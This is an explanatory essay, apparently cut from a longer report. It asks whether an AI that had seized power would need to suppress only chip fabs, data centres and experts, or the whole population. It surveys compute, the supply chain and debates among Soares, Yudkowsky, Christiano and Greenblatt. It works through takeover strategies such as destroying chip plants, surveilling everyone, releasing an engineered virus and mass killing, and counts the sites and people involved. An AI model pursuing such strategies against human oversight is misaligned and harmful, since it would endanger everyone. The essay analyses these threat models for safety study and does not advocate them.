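# Would an AI that seized power need to suppress only the AI and chip industries, or the whole population?

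## What does it take to build a powerful AI?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power, against the wishes of their developers and of people generally. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "loss of control", for scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems or has a clear way to regain control. A model that copied itself onto rented servers and hid there would fit that description even if it held no power. Here, "the dominant AI" means the AI system, or group of cooperating systems, that holds power after a takeover.

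People built the AI that took over, so they might also build a rival AI, meaning a later one capable enough to threaten it. The dominant AI would have an obvious reason to prevent this. This discussion covers what would follow a takeover, regardless of how likely one is.

Nobody knows exactly what it would take to build a rival AI. The best guide is how companies now build frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

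### The inputs

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units connected together. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A training program, rather than a person, chooses the weights. It feeds the network examples, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. The weights store what the finished model has learned, and they fit in a computer file.

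*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to building a powerful AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Skilled people have to produce all three and make them work together.

Most of the data is text, images and other material from the internet, which workers collect, clean and filter. Training sets have grown from billions to trillions of data points, according to Bengio and colleagues, and developers increasingly add synthetic data generated by other software.

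Algorithms are the layout of the network and the procedure for adjusting its weights. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same hardware. The standard example is the transformer, the network design behind most leading models. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors had about the same data and computing power as earlier researchers, so the advance came from the idea. The staff needed include researchers who invent algorithms, engineers who keep huge groups of machines working together, and people who grade a model's answers so that it can learn from the grades.

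Computing power is the largest cost of building a powerful AI. It comes from accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, reports that chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. Companies have reason to spend this much, because researchers have found "scaling laws", relationships in which a model's errors shrink smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and the size of the network together. The laws predict particular skills less reliably, because a skill can appear suddenly. But over the past fifteen years, simple methods with more computing power have tended to beat clever methods with less.

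### Training a model and running it

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training a recent frontier model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one operation every second, this would take about 400 million years. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run whose size outsiders have been able to estimate was for xAI's model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

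During pre-training, which lasts weeks or months, the model learns from most of its training data. Post-training then refines it, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. After that, the weights can stay fixed. Using the model to answer a request is called "inference". Ostrovsky estimates that a typical chatbot response takes somewhat more than 10¹⁴ operations. By that estimate, one frontier training run takes about as many operations as a trillion responses.

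Training a frontier model from scratch is an industrial-scale project, but running one copy of a finished model took perhaps a few dozen chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. Anyone who already has the weights can skip training, the most expensive step.

Developing and using a powerful AI takes much more computing power than the final training run alone. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more computing power each time someone uses them. Bengio and colleagues credit much recent progress to this technique and to better post-training. Companies' experiments, dead ends and unreleased models also use many times as much computing power as the final run. A group repeating a known recipe could avoid some of that waste, though published work rarely gives the whole recipe.

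### Why training takes thousands of chips

A single accelerator is far too slow to train a powerful AI. The A100, which the chip designer Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, one A100 would need more than 50,000 years to train Grok 4. Even 25,000 of them, the number OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, would need about two years of running nonstop. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia chips from the generation after the A100.

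Developers could use fewer chips and train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that training runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. This limit would matter less to people building a rival AI in secret, who might accept a run of several years if they could keep it hidden that long.

The chips must also work together. Each does a share of the arithmetic, and they have to pool their results before the next adjustment of the weights can begin, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Engineers therefore pack the chips tightly together and join them with high-speed links. For the same reason, a hundred thousand chips in a hundred thousand homes are much worse for training than the same chips in one building.

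Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them can mislead. Their combined capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 accelerator scores about 2.3, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure allows comparison across makers and generations, but it relies on specifications, and real performance can fall short of those.

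### From a design to a data centre

Many steps have to go right before an H100 can do any of this work. Engineers at Nvidia first turn a list of requirements into a model of the circuit, then use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. For a cutting-edge AI chip, this takes a year or more. The layout fits only one manufacturing process at one chipmaker, because the designers work from technical files that the chipmaker supplies, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

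Nvidia does not own a factory that can make the chip, so it sends the layout to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips. The factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a 300-millimetre disc of extremely pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned plate that works like a stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and other machines etch away the material under the gaps. Further steps alter the electrical properties of the silicon and lay down metal wiring. The cycle repeats layer by layer, through hundreds of steps, and a small contamination at any of them can ruin chips. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. The line is almost fully automated, but engineers and technicians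 maintain it and work to reduce defects.

The finished wafer goes to another facility, where workers and machines cut it into individual chips and test them. The H100's processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips that feed it data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory, which is the most expensive part of an AI chip. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a shared base that carries signals between them. According to Epoch AI, the processor is made roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaged roughly eight weeks before.

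A shortage at any step in the supply chain holds up every later step. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main form of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. Memory and packaging therefore limited output that year more than processor production did.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. One of Nvidia's current racks is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A data centre is a set of buildings full of these racks, along with the equipment to power and cool them. Less than half of the electricity an AI data centre uses reaches the chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs as much power as the city of Seattle and takes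 a few thousand workers about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

### Which inputs can anyone control?

Sastry and colleagues asked which of the inputs a government regulator could realistically control. They chose computing power, for four reasons.

Computing power is detectable, because a large data centre needs a lot of electricity and rows of outdoor cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms at several steps and only one at some.

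The paper rates each input on the four properties, and adds the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

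The paper's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but its reasoning for the low scores is hard to dispute. An algorithm is information, so once someone publishes it, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Data are also hard to control for this reason, and so are the weights of a trained model once they leak or their developer releases them.

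Even computing power scores highly mainly when it is concentrated in large amounts. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images do not show what a data centre's computers are doing. Methods for spreading one training run across several sites are also improving, and Bengio and colleagues report that many AI projects already depend less on large central facilities than they did.

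The scores for skilled people need more adjustment when the controller is a dominant AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties, such as privacy and freedom of association, rightly limit how far a government may control researchers. They also note that talent is hard to measure. An AI that had seized power against human wishes might not respect those liberties, and could watch, confine or kill the experts it identified. It would still have to identify them, and other people could learn from the papers, textbooks and program code already in circulation.

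Frontier developers currently cannot do without the input that is easiest to control, but the knowledge of how to use it is widespread and very hard to take back. Could a dominant AI prevent a rival by controlling or destroying only the plants, computers and experts needed to build one? Or would what people could still do afterwards force it to control, disable or kill far more of the population?

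## Must a dominant AI control everyone, or only those who could build a rival?

Nate Soares makes the argument for controlling everyone in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI takeover for many years. He asks what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would do if it were completely indifferent to people.

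Most of Soares's answer concerns energy and raw materials, which the AI would take from the living world and the sun without caring who died. But he also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them. Even if they had no chance against the first one themselves, their next one could be a real problem for it. Soares thinks killing everyone would probably be easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure safe against whatever people built next. He adds in a footnote that it would also be much easier than monitoring everyone, because people would try to evade the monitoring.

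Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. People who built one AI capable of taking over could build another.
2. The new AI could threaten the dominant AI, even if people alone could not.
3. Removing particular plants, computers and experts would not reliably stop them.
4. The dominant AI would therefore have to monitor everyone or disable everyone.
5. Killing people is easier than monitoring clever opponents.

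Soares does not state the third step. He compares killing everyone with two alternatives, hardening infrastructure and monitoring everyone, but does not discuss stopping a rival by controlling or destroying only the factories, computers and experts needed to build it. If such targeted suppression worked, the dominant AI would not have to choose between watching everyone and killing everyone.

Several people who commented on the essay argued for something narrower or milder. Together with the amount of hardware that frontier training takes, their points make a case for the opposite conclusion:

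1. Nobody can build a rival AI without large numbers of accelerators.
2. The dominant AI could take or destroy the accelerators and keep people from making more.
3. Without a rival AI, people could not seriously threaten the dominant AI.
4. The dominant AI could contain any remaining threat at very little cost.
5. It would therefore have no need to control most people, or to kill them.

One commenter on Soares's essay thought an AI could very easily take all the GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator) without killing anyone. On this view, an AI would rarely kill people only because it feared they would build another AI.

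### Could people do it again?

No single group of people could build a frontier AI from nothing, because the company that trains the model depends on a long supply chain for its chips. Another commenter argued that people who had built one AI would very probably manage a second, which is a fair inference if that supply chain still exists. After a takeover, however, the dominant AI might have removed large parts of it. Unlike the first builders, the survivors would know that a frontier AI can be built and roughly how, but they would still need the hardware.

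The discussion under the essay includes a good objection to the idea that a second AI would endanger the first. A superintelligence is much better than people at building the next superintelligence, so by the time people had finished theirs, the dominant AI would have improved itself far beyond it. Someone replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The objector then said that a rival built by people would matter only if AI capability leveled off somewhere above the human level, so that latecomers could get close to the leader.

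Nobody knows whether it levels off. But even a rival well behind the dominant AI might break into some of its computers or help people plan attacks on its power supply. So the size of the risk in the second step of Soares's argument depends on how much hardware people keep and how long the dominant AI has had to improve.

### Would taking the chips be enough?

The best-known example of an AI suppressing other AI by attacking hardware comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he described an AI that burns all the world's GPUs.

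The AI in this example is working for people. Yudkowsky argued that whoever first built a powerful AI they could trust would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He also argued that no AI capable of such an act could be safe merely because it was weak. He used burning the GPUs to give readers a rough idea of the power required, and called it a mild overestimate. He did not recommend doing it. It would take microscopic machines that could find chips anywhere on the Earth's surface without hurting anyone, and he thought it would be needlessly hard to give an AI control of such machines safely.

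The example is still useful for thinking about a hostile AI, because people without GPUs would face the same obstacles no matter who had burned them. In an online discussion in late 2021, someone suggested a cruder pivotal act, destroying every fab with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that within a generation people would rebuild the fabs, or improve their algorithms so much that the old GPU farms would be enough. He thought machines that melted the GPU farms and then stopped anyone from networking GPUs together would hold AI back indefinitely.

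Another participant pointed out that people could get around even that by using ordinary processors, which can do much of the same work as GPUs, though more slowly. Chip designers could also study what the machines were looking for and design an accelerator that the machines wouldn't detect. Yudkowsky's side conceded that the AI might need to do more, but argued that an AI this powerful would be able to do it.

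Unlike the melting machines, which stay in place, a single nuclear strike on the chip industry only delays rivals. The length of the delay depends on how fast people can rebuild and what they can do with the chips they already have. To suppress rivals permanently, the dominant AI has to keep looking for them.

How widely a dominant AI has to search for rivals depends on the smallest project that could produce one. If that project needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, the AI can monitor the power grid and satellite images. If a few hundred chips in a basement are enough, it has to search buildings. If ordinary computers are enough, anyone who owns one could be building a rival, so a policy of controlling only potential rivals would cover much of the population.

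### Missiles and sabotage

People could fight back without building a rival AI. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missile attacks and sabotage as well as a competing AI. It might therefore release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to do without human workers, so that the rest of its plan depended much less on what people did.

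An AI that took over only the chip industry could still be attacked with missiles. Another essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, argues that an AI running in a few data centres is vulnerable to airstrikes, sabotage and power cuts, and that it needs a constant supply of electricity, which people can live without. If it tried to end this dependence by building ordinary robots and factories, people would see them and could attack before it finished.

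This is a serious problem for the narrow argument, whose third step treats a rival AI as the only threat. But it does not show that the dominant AI has to control everyone. A small number of governments have long-range missiles, and the missile crews work at a limited number of bases. An AI that had seized effectively all power would presumably have dealt with them already. Even with these governments and crews included, the AI would have to control only a small fraction of the world's eight billion people.

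Sabotage is harder to contain. Power lines run for long distances through open country, and someone with no special knowledge can bring one down. To prevent this, the AI would have to watch a great many people or move its computers and power plants out of people's reach. Moving them might require fewer resources if the AI had plenty of robots, though it would take time.

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that mass killing would usually be the best answer to these threats. He noted that successful human coups often kill surprisingly few people, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. The commenter had already called this a weak comparison, since human plotters generally need people to rule over and an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries whose wealth is mostly minerals also need very few citizens. Someone else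 pointed out that those rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that a massacre can bring sanctions.

The comparison is shaky. Greenblatt's better argument is that an AI still gaining power gradually has a lot to lose from a failed attack. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a takeover, the AIs kill people only at the end, when it makes almost no difference to their chances of success. Killing large numbers earlier would have made the outcome less predictable and might have provoked a stronger response. Greenblatt also asked how much more an AI would gain by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%. Killing 30% might already break up any organised resistance, in which case the extra deaths would add little to the AI's security.

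However, he wrote that an AI that had taken over without becoming completely dominant might slightly or significantly improve its odds of keeping power by exterminating most people. The danger may be greatest when the AI could survive the reaction to a massacre but could not yet safely ignore the survivors.

### What would it cost to watch everyone?

In the longest reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), argued that both burdens compared in Soares's footnote might be small. He wrote that an AI would gain perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he said, could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and still face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of people seriously inconveniencing it. For comparison,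 a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year.

These are Christiano's guesses. Another commenter made them more concrete in a reply to the footnote, arguing that an AI society could maintain several superintelligent police for every person. The police would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep a human body alive. They could also run the place where people lived and look after its technical systems. They would be copies of the same software and robots that the AI society used everywhere else.

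If this is right, clever people could not realistically evade the police, who would outnumber them and be much cleverer. But the reply describes a mature AI economy. The AI would have far fewer resources in the first months after a takeover, at least if it had to rely on hardware people had built.

Using one accelerator to monitor each person would take more than 11 terawatts, about three times the world's average electricity output. Each accelerator in one of Nvidia's current racks accounts for about 1,400 watts, compared with about 100 watts for a human body. The largest known AI data centre has roughly one H100-equivalent for every 5,500 people on Earth. The real requirement would be far lower than one accelerator per person, because most people are doing nothing suspicious most of the time and one accelerator could monitor many of them. The AI would still need sensors in places that have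 none today, and robots or human collaborators to act on what it found.

Universal monitoring therefore seems likely to take a lot of resources at first and few later. People would also have the most chips, the freshest skills and the most weapons in that early period. Christiano allowed for this problem when he listed, among the reasons a weak AI might kill a lot of people, the difficulty of making sure they were no threat in any other way.

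Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would shorten the period in which monitoring is hard and make his point about rivals less important, but it would not affect his point about energy and raw materials.

The footnote could still be correct. Monitoring people might take very few resources, and killing them might take even fewer. That tiny saving would be reason enough for an AI that was completely indifferent to people, which is the case Soares set out to discuss, but it might not be for one that cared about them even slightly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could keep humanity alive and harmless using few resources, but would have to care enough to do so.

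### Controlling people and killing them

Discussions of takeover often confuse how many people the AI controls (breadth) with how many it kills (lethality). A world with several AI police for each person would be about as thoroughly controlled as a world can be, even though nobody would have to die. So Christiano and the commenter who proposed AI police were not really arguing for narrow control.

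Suppressing only those who could build a rival could still kill many people. A nuclear weapon aimed at a fab would also kill people nearby who had never worked on a chip. Destroying technology could also kill people unintentionally. One commenter under Soares's essay suggested that a superintelligence would find it easier to destroy all human technology than to kill everyone, since eight billion people without technology would not build a rival any time soon. The commenter added that most people depend on global supply chains to survive, so the result might be just as bad for them.

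The table sets out five steps from narrow to broad control, each adding to the ones above it. The right-hand column gives the residual capability, which is what people could still build or do afterwards.

| Step | What the dominant AI controls or destroys | Residual capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fabs and large data centres | The plants that make advanced chips and the biggest computing sites | Experts, smaller groups of accelerators, ordinary computers, downloaded models |
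| 2. Experts | The people who know how to make the chips or train frontier models | Smaller groups of accelerators, ordinary computers, published knowledge |
| 3. All accelerators | Every GPU and similar chip, including those in universities, offices and homes | Ordinary computers, published knowledge, the ability to train new experts |
| 4. Surveillance of everyone | What all people do, so that it can stop forbidden projects early | Only what people could do unnoticed or faster than the AI could react |
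| 5. Disablement of everyone | People's physical ability to act, by confining them, taking away their technology or killing them | Little or nothing |

Targeted suppression covers the first three steps. Population-wide disablement, in the broad sense of leaving people in general unable to resist or build a rival, covers the last two. The boundary between them is somewhat blurred. Gaming computers contain GPUs, so taking every accelerator would mean entering a very large number of homes. An AI that could do that reliably would have much of what it needs to watch everyone.

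Weapons and sabotage do not belong to any single step in the table. A dominant AI could disarm governments at any of the five steps, and it might have to do so before the first one. The first step also need not involve destruction, since an AI that needed more chips would have a reason to take over the fabs and keep them running.

Only the fifth step could include killing everyone, and that is one of several options at that step. Whether the AI would choose it depends partly on what it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a supplement to their book on AI takeover, that a superintelligence would have more efficient options than people for almost any purpose. It could build better workers, and if it wanted a range of opinions, it could design a range of AI minds. If they are right, a dominant AI would gain nothing by feeding and guarding its captives,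 and their survival would depend on whether it cared about them or had some outside reason to keep them.

Greenblatt thinks it fairly likely that an AI would have at least a slight motive of this kind, possibly because someone else would reward it for keeping people alive. He thinks such a motive could be enough to make an AI build shelters for people before its factories ruined the environment, because it would lose so little by waiting. But it probably would not stop the AI from killing people when their deaths made its takeover more likely to succeed. So an AI that would look after people once it was secure might still kill many of them to become secure.

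### Which facts would settle it?

People can investigate much of this dispute before any takeover, because how many people an AI would have to control depends more on chips, software, experts and weapons than on its motives. Those motives can't be investigated in advance, but they mainly affect how many people the AI would kill.

The narrow argument depends on the chip industry being both concentrated and slow to rebuild. If a few hundred sites and a few thousand people could not be replaced for decades, the first two steps might hold rivals off long enough for the dominant AI to become unassailable. If other people could learn the work and replace the plants within several years, the AI would have to suppress the industry repeatedly, and would need to know where to look. A government would also need to know how concentrated the industry is and how quickly it could be rebuilt before acting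 on AI researcher David Krueger's proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain.

Destroying every fab would not remove the chips already in use or the models already on people's hard drives. If improved algorithms let someone build a rival with a modest number of old accelerators, the AI would have to move to the third step, or to the fourth if ordinary computers were enough.

An authority may be unable to control experts without controlling the society around them, because it would also have to keep new people from learning the trade, possibly for generations.

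The size of the AI's lead over people matters at every step. With a large lead and plenty of robots, the AI could monitor people with little effort and survive sabotage. If its lead were small, it would still depend on power lines that people could cut, and it might see mass killing as the safer course even if nobody could build a rival.

Even if the AI attacked only a few thousand sites to destroy chip plants and chips, it could kill people outside the AI and chip industries, because hospitals, power grids and food supplies all use computers. It is unclear how many would die.

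## How many sites and people does advanced chipmaking depend on?

People who study AI policy often describe the chip supply chain as extremely narrow. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at Soares's institute that has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, writes that TSMC makes almost all AI processors in "only a couple of plants" and that relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI. In *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, the venture capitalist Toews (2023) traced nearly all AI processors to a single facility.

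If this is right, targeted suppression would need to cover fewer than a few thousand facilities and experts. But both descriptions cover only the newest accelerators, and people trying to build a rival AI could settle for worse ones. The number of targets therefore depends on who could take over each stage of the work, as well as on who does it today.

### Chip design

Epoch AI tracks accelerators from five designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Other companies can design them too. Toews's 2023 list of TSMC's AI customers also included Microsoft and the smaller firms Cerebras, SambaNova and Untether. Nearly all designers depend on specialised layout software, and three firms lead that market.

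Design is probably the easiest stage to replace, because a finished design is a set of files. Anyone with the files for an H100 could do without Nvidia, but would still need the TSMC process that Nvidia designed the chip for.

### Leading-edge fabs

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at or near the leading edge, meaning the most advanced processes in mass production. TSMC is far ahead, though its share depends on which market is measured. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) estimates that TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, gives it 75% of the revenue of foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung had 6.4% and China's SMIC 5%. IDC (2026) defines the industry more widely and expects TSMC to have 44% of it this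 year. The 90% figure is the most relevant here because the other two markets include many chips that are no use for training AI.

Samsung and Intel could partly replace TSMC. Both had products with 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was due in the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But "2-nanometre" is now largely a marketing label, so the chips may not be equally good. Counterpoint Research also finds that Samsung still has to improve its yield, the proportion of chips that work, before it can win many orders. Toews puts Samsung's yield at between 10% and 20% when it began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, compared with as much as 80% at TSMC.

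A low yield is ruinous for a company that has to compete on price, but it would matter less to people who needed accelerators whatever they cost. Those people would also be less constrained by the economics that drove other firms out of the business. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker backed by Abu Dhabi, spent billions of dollars trying to keep up with TSMC and gave up in 2018 because it couldn't justify the investment at its size. Chipmaking is concentrated today partly because few firms can do it profitably, so the number of organisations that could ever do the work is somewhat larger than the number that do it now.

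*The chip landscape*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a much larger count, finding 48 fabs that can make "advanced logic", which means processors with a feature size below 20 nanometres. Almost all of them make only advanced logic. The 48 include plants that make processors for phones and personal computers, some using processes several generations old.

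A fab with no EUV lithography machines could in principle make the kind of chip that OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, the world's leading model in 2023. That chip, Nvidia's A100, is made with a 7-nanometre process, and according to the OECD, fabs need EUV only for processes of 5 nanometres and below. Whether such chips would be enough for a rival AI depends on how much computing it needs.

### EUV machines and their optics

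The supply chain is narrowest at EUV lithography, where ASML still has no competitor, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. All the lenses and mirrors in ASML's lithography machines come from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML says it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not produce optics for a prolonged period.

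Nobody can currently replace either company, but a sole supplier can be a very large organisation. ASML has more than 44,000 employees, about 5,100 suppliers and factories in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Many of its components, especially those for EUV machines, have only one supplier each, so ASML also depends on little-known companies in the way it depends on Zeiss. Engineers with the right expertise are scarce and ASML typically can't hire them from other industries, so it invests heavily in training its own.

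Chipmakers can substitute DUV lithography for EUV by exposing the same layer several times to print finer patterns, which adds steps and tends to lower the yield. DUV machines are far more common than EUV machines. ASML sold 279 of them in 2025, and about 95% of all the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. At sales of a few hundred a year, several thousand DUV machines are probably in use.

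### Memory, packaging and materials

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so any of the three can apparently expand quickly by taking market share from the others. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but according to CNAS, repeated gluts bankrupted one after another.

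The chips in those memory stacks are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. A DRAM maker can therefore already produce the basic component, but it still has to learn to stack and connect the chips. A fourth firm, China's CXMT, raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in a year. Designers could also build an accelerator around ordinary DRAM, but it would be much slower at running large models. The OECD counts 79 fabs that can make DRAM or flash memory, the type that stores files. Companies plan the biggest increases in capacity in South Korea and the United States.

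Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, also depends heavily on TSMC. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's method, according to CNAS. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a packaging shortage, which other companies could not fill quickly enough. In the longer run, this stage should be easier to replace than EUV because the patterns are much coarser. ASML's new packaging machine uses light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres, longer than any DUV laser's. The Taiwanese firm ASE is investing in a new advanced packaging plant, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report*.

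Materials are harder to count because chipmakers use so many, including some that other industries also use. ASML warns that particular countries control some of the raw materials the industry relies on, and that China has restricted exports of certain minerals. An export restriction shows that other sources are expensive or slow to develop, not that there are none.

### New plants outside Taiwan

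Advanced chipmaking is spreading to more countries. TSMC's first fab in Arizona now makes 4-nanometre chips, the same generation as the H100, and CNAS reports that the company plans five more fabs there as part of a $165 billion investment. In Japan, Rapidus, a newer company, has made prototype 2-nanometre chips, and Micron is building an advanced memory fab.

Taiwan's fabs can process 1.55 million wafers of advanced logic a month and American fabs 0.84 million, according to the OECD, which converts wafers to a standard size. Companies plan to add 0.62 million in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If they build all of it, Taiwan's capacity would go from almost twice that of the United States to about 1.4 times. Plans like these are often delayed, and each fab takes years to build.

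However, the same few companies own most of the new plants. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 68% at the start of 2025 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, even as it expanded abroad. The Arizona plants are a big improvement for a government worried about a war over Taiwan, but they would matter less to an AI that already had power everywhere. Although the AI would have to control more sites, and more trained people in more places, the number of leading-edge fabs would still be in the dozens.

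### From dozens to hundreds of thousands

Most of the world's fabs are far behind the leading edge. The OECD lists 1,326 in production, but cautions that its data probably understate China's capacity. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, lists 1,612 fabs and production lines in its *World Fab Forecast* (2026), including 150 that have not started volume production. Many of them make only power chips, sensors and other parts that cannot train an AI. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* lists a narrower group of 424 fabs and lines, which handle the wafer size that AI chipmakers use.

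Epoch AI has identified 99 large AI data centres, which together can draw more power than New York City does at its peak. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they held about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. If the remaining capacity were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 215 sites in total. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest sites first and misses many smaller ones.

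Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives a high figure of 1,360 data centres owned or leased by the largest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025. These also run search engines, shops and games, so some may have few accelerators. By July 2026, almost 1,500 more large data centres were in the pipeline, according to Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, finds that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development.

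Experts are much harder to count than buildings, and the figures for them here are little more than guesses. If each of the 48 advanced-logic fabs needs 500 process engineers, who set up and adjust the manufacturing steps, the total would be 24,000. A very loose upper limit is the 1.3 million electronics industry professionals whom SEMI (2023) says it connects, many of whom have never worked in a fab.

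Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* identifies five companies at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025. If each has 200 AI researchers who could lead an important part of a frontier training run, there are 1,000 such researchers in total. Including former employees and staff at companies slightly behind the frontier might raise the total to 10,000 or more.

| Group | Low figure | High figure | Why they differ |
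|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of EUV machines and their optics | 2 firms | About 5,100 firms | The high figure includes all of ASML's suppliers |
| Fabs for AI processors | About 2 | 48 | The high figure includes all fabs for processors below 20 nanometres |
| Memory makers | 3 firms | 79 fabs | The high figure includes ordinary DRAM and flash memory |
| All fabs | 1,326 | 1,462 | OECD and SEMI count differently; neither figure includes future plants |
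| Large AI data centres | 99 | 1,360 | The high figure includes big data centres that may do little AI work |
| Chip process engineers | 24,000 (a guess) | Under 1.3 million | The high figure includes everyone in the industry whom SEMI says it connects |
| Researchers able to train a frontier model | 1,000 (a guess) | 10,000 or more (a guess) | The high figure includes people outside the leading companies |

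The total depends mostly on whether one counts people. The advanced-logic fabs, ASML and Zeiss account for a few dozen sites. Adding the memory fabs and the 99 known AI data centres brings the total to around 230. All the fabs now in production and all 1,360 of the big companies' data centres come to about 2,700, so on almost any definition there are a few thousand facilities at most.

The experts number only in the thousands if the list stops at those who lead the work today, perhaps a thousand AI researchers and a few thousand senior chip engineers. But the engineers who work under them could take over at least some of their jobs, and including them brings the total to tens of thousands. Adding the staff of equipment makers and their suppliers, and people in older fabs who could retrain, probably brings it to hundreds of thousands. Even 1.3 million people would be only about one in every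 6,000 people worldwide.

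## How long would it take to rebuild advanced chipmaking?

If a dominant AI destroyed the chip industry once and then left people alone, they would start rebuilding it. Replacing fabs and the machines inside them takes years. If people had also lost the companies that supply the machines, or the engineers who know how to build and run everything, rebuilding could take decades.

### Fabs and their machines

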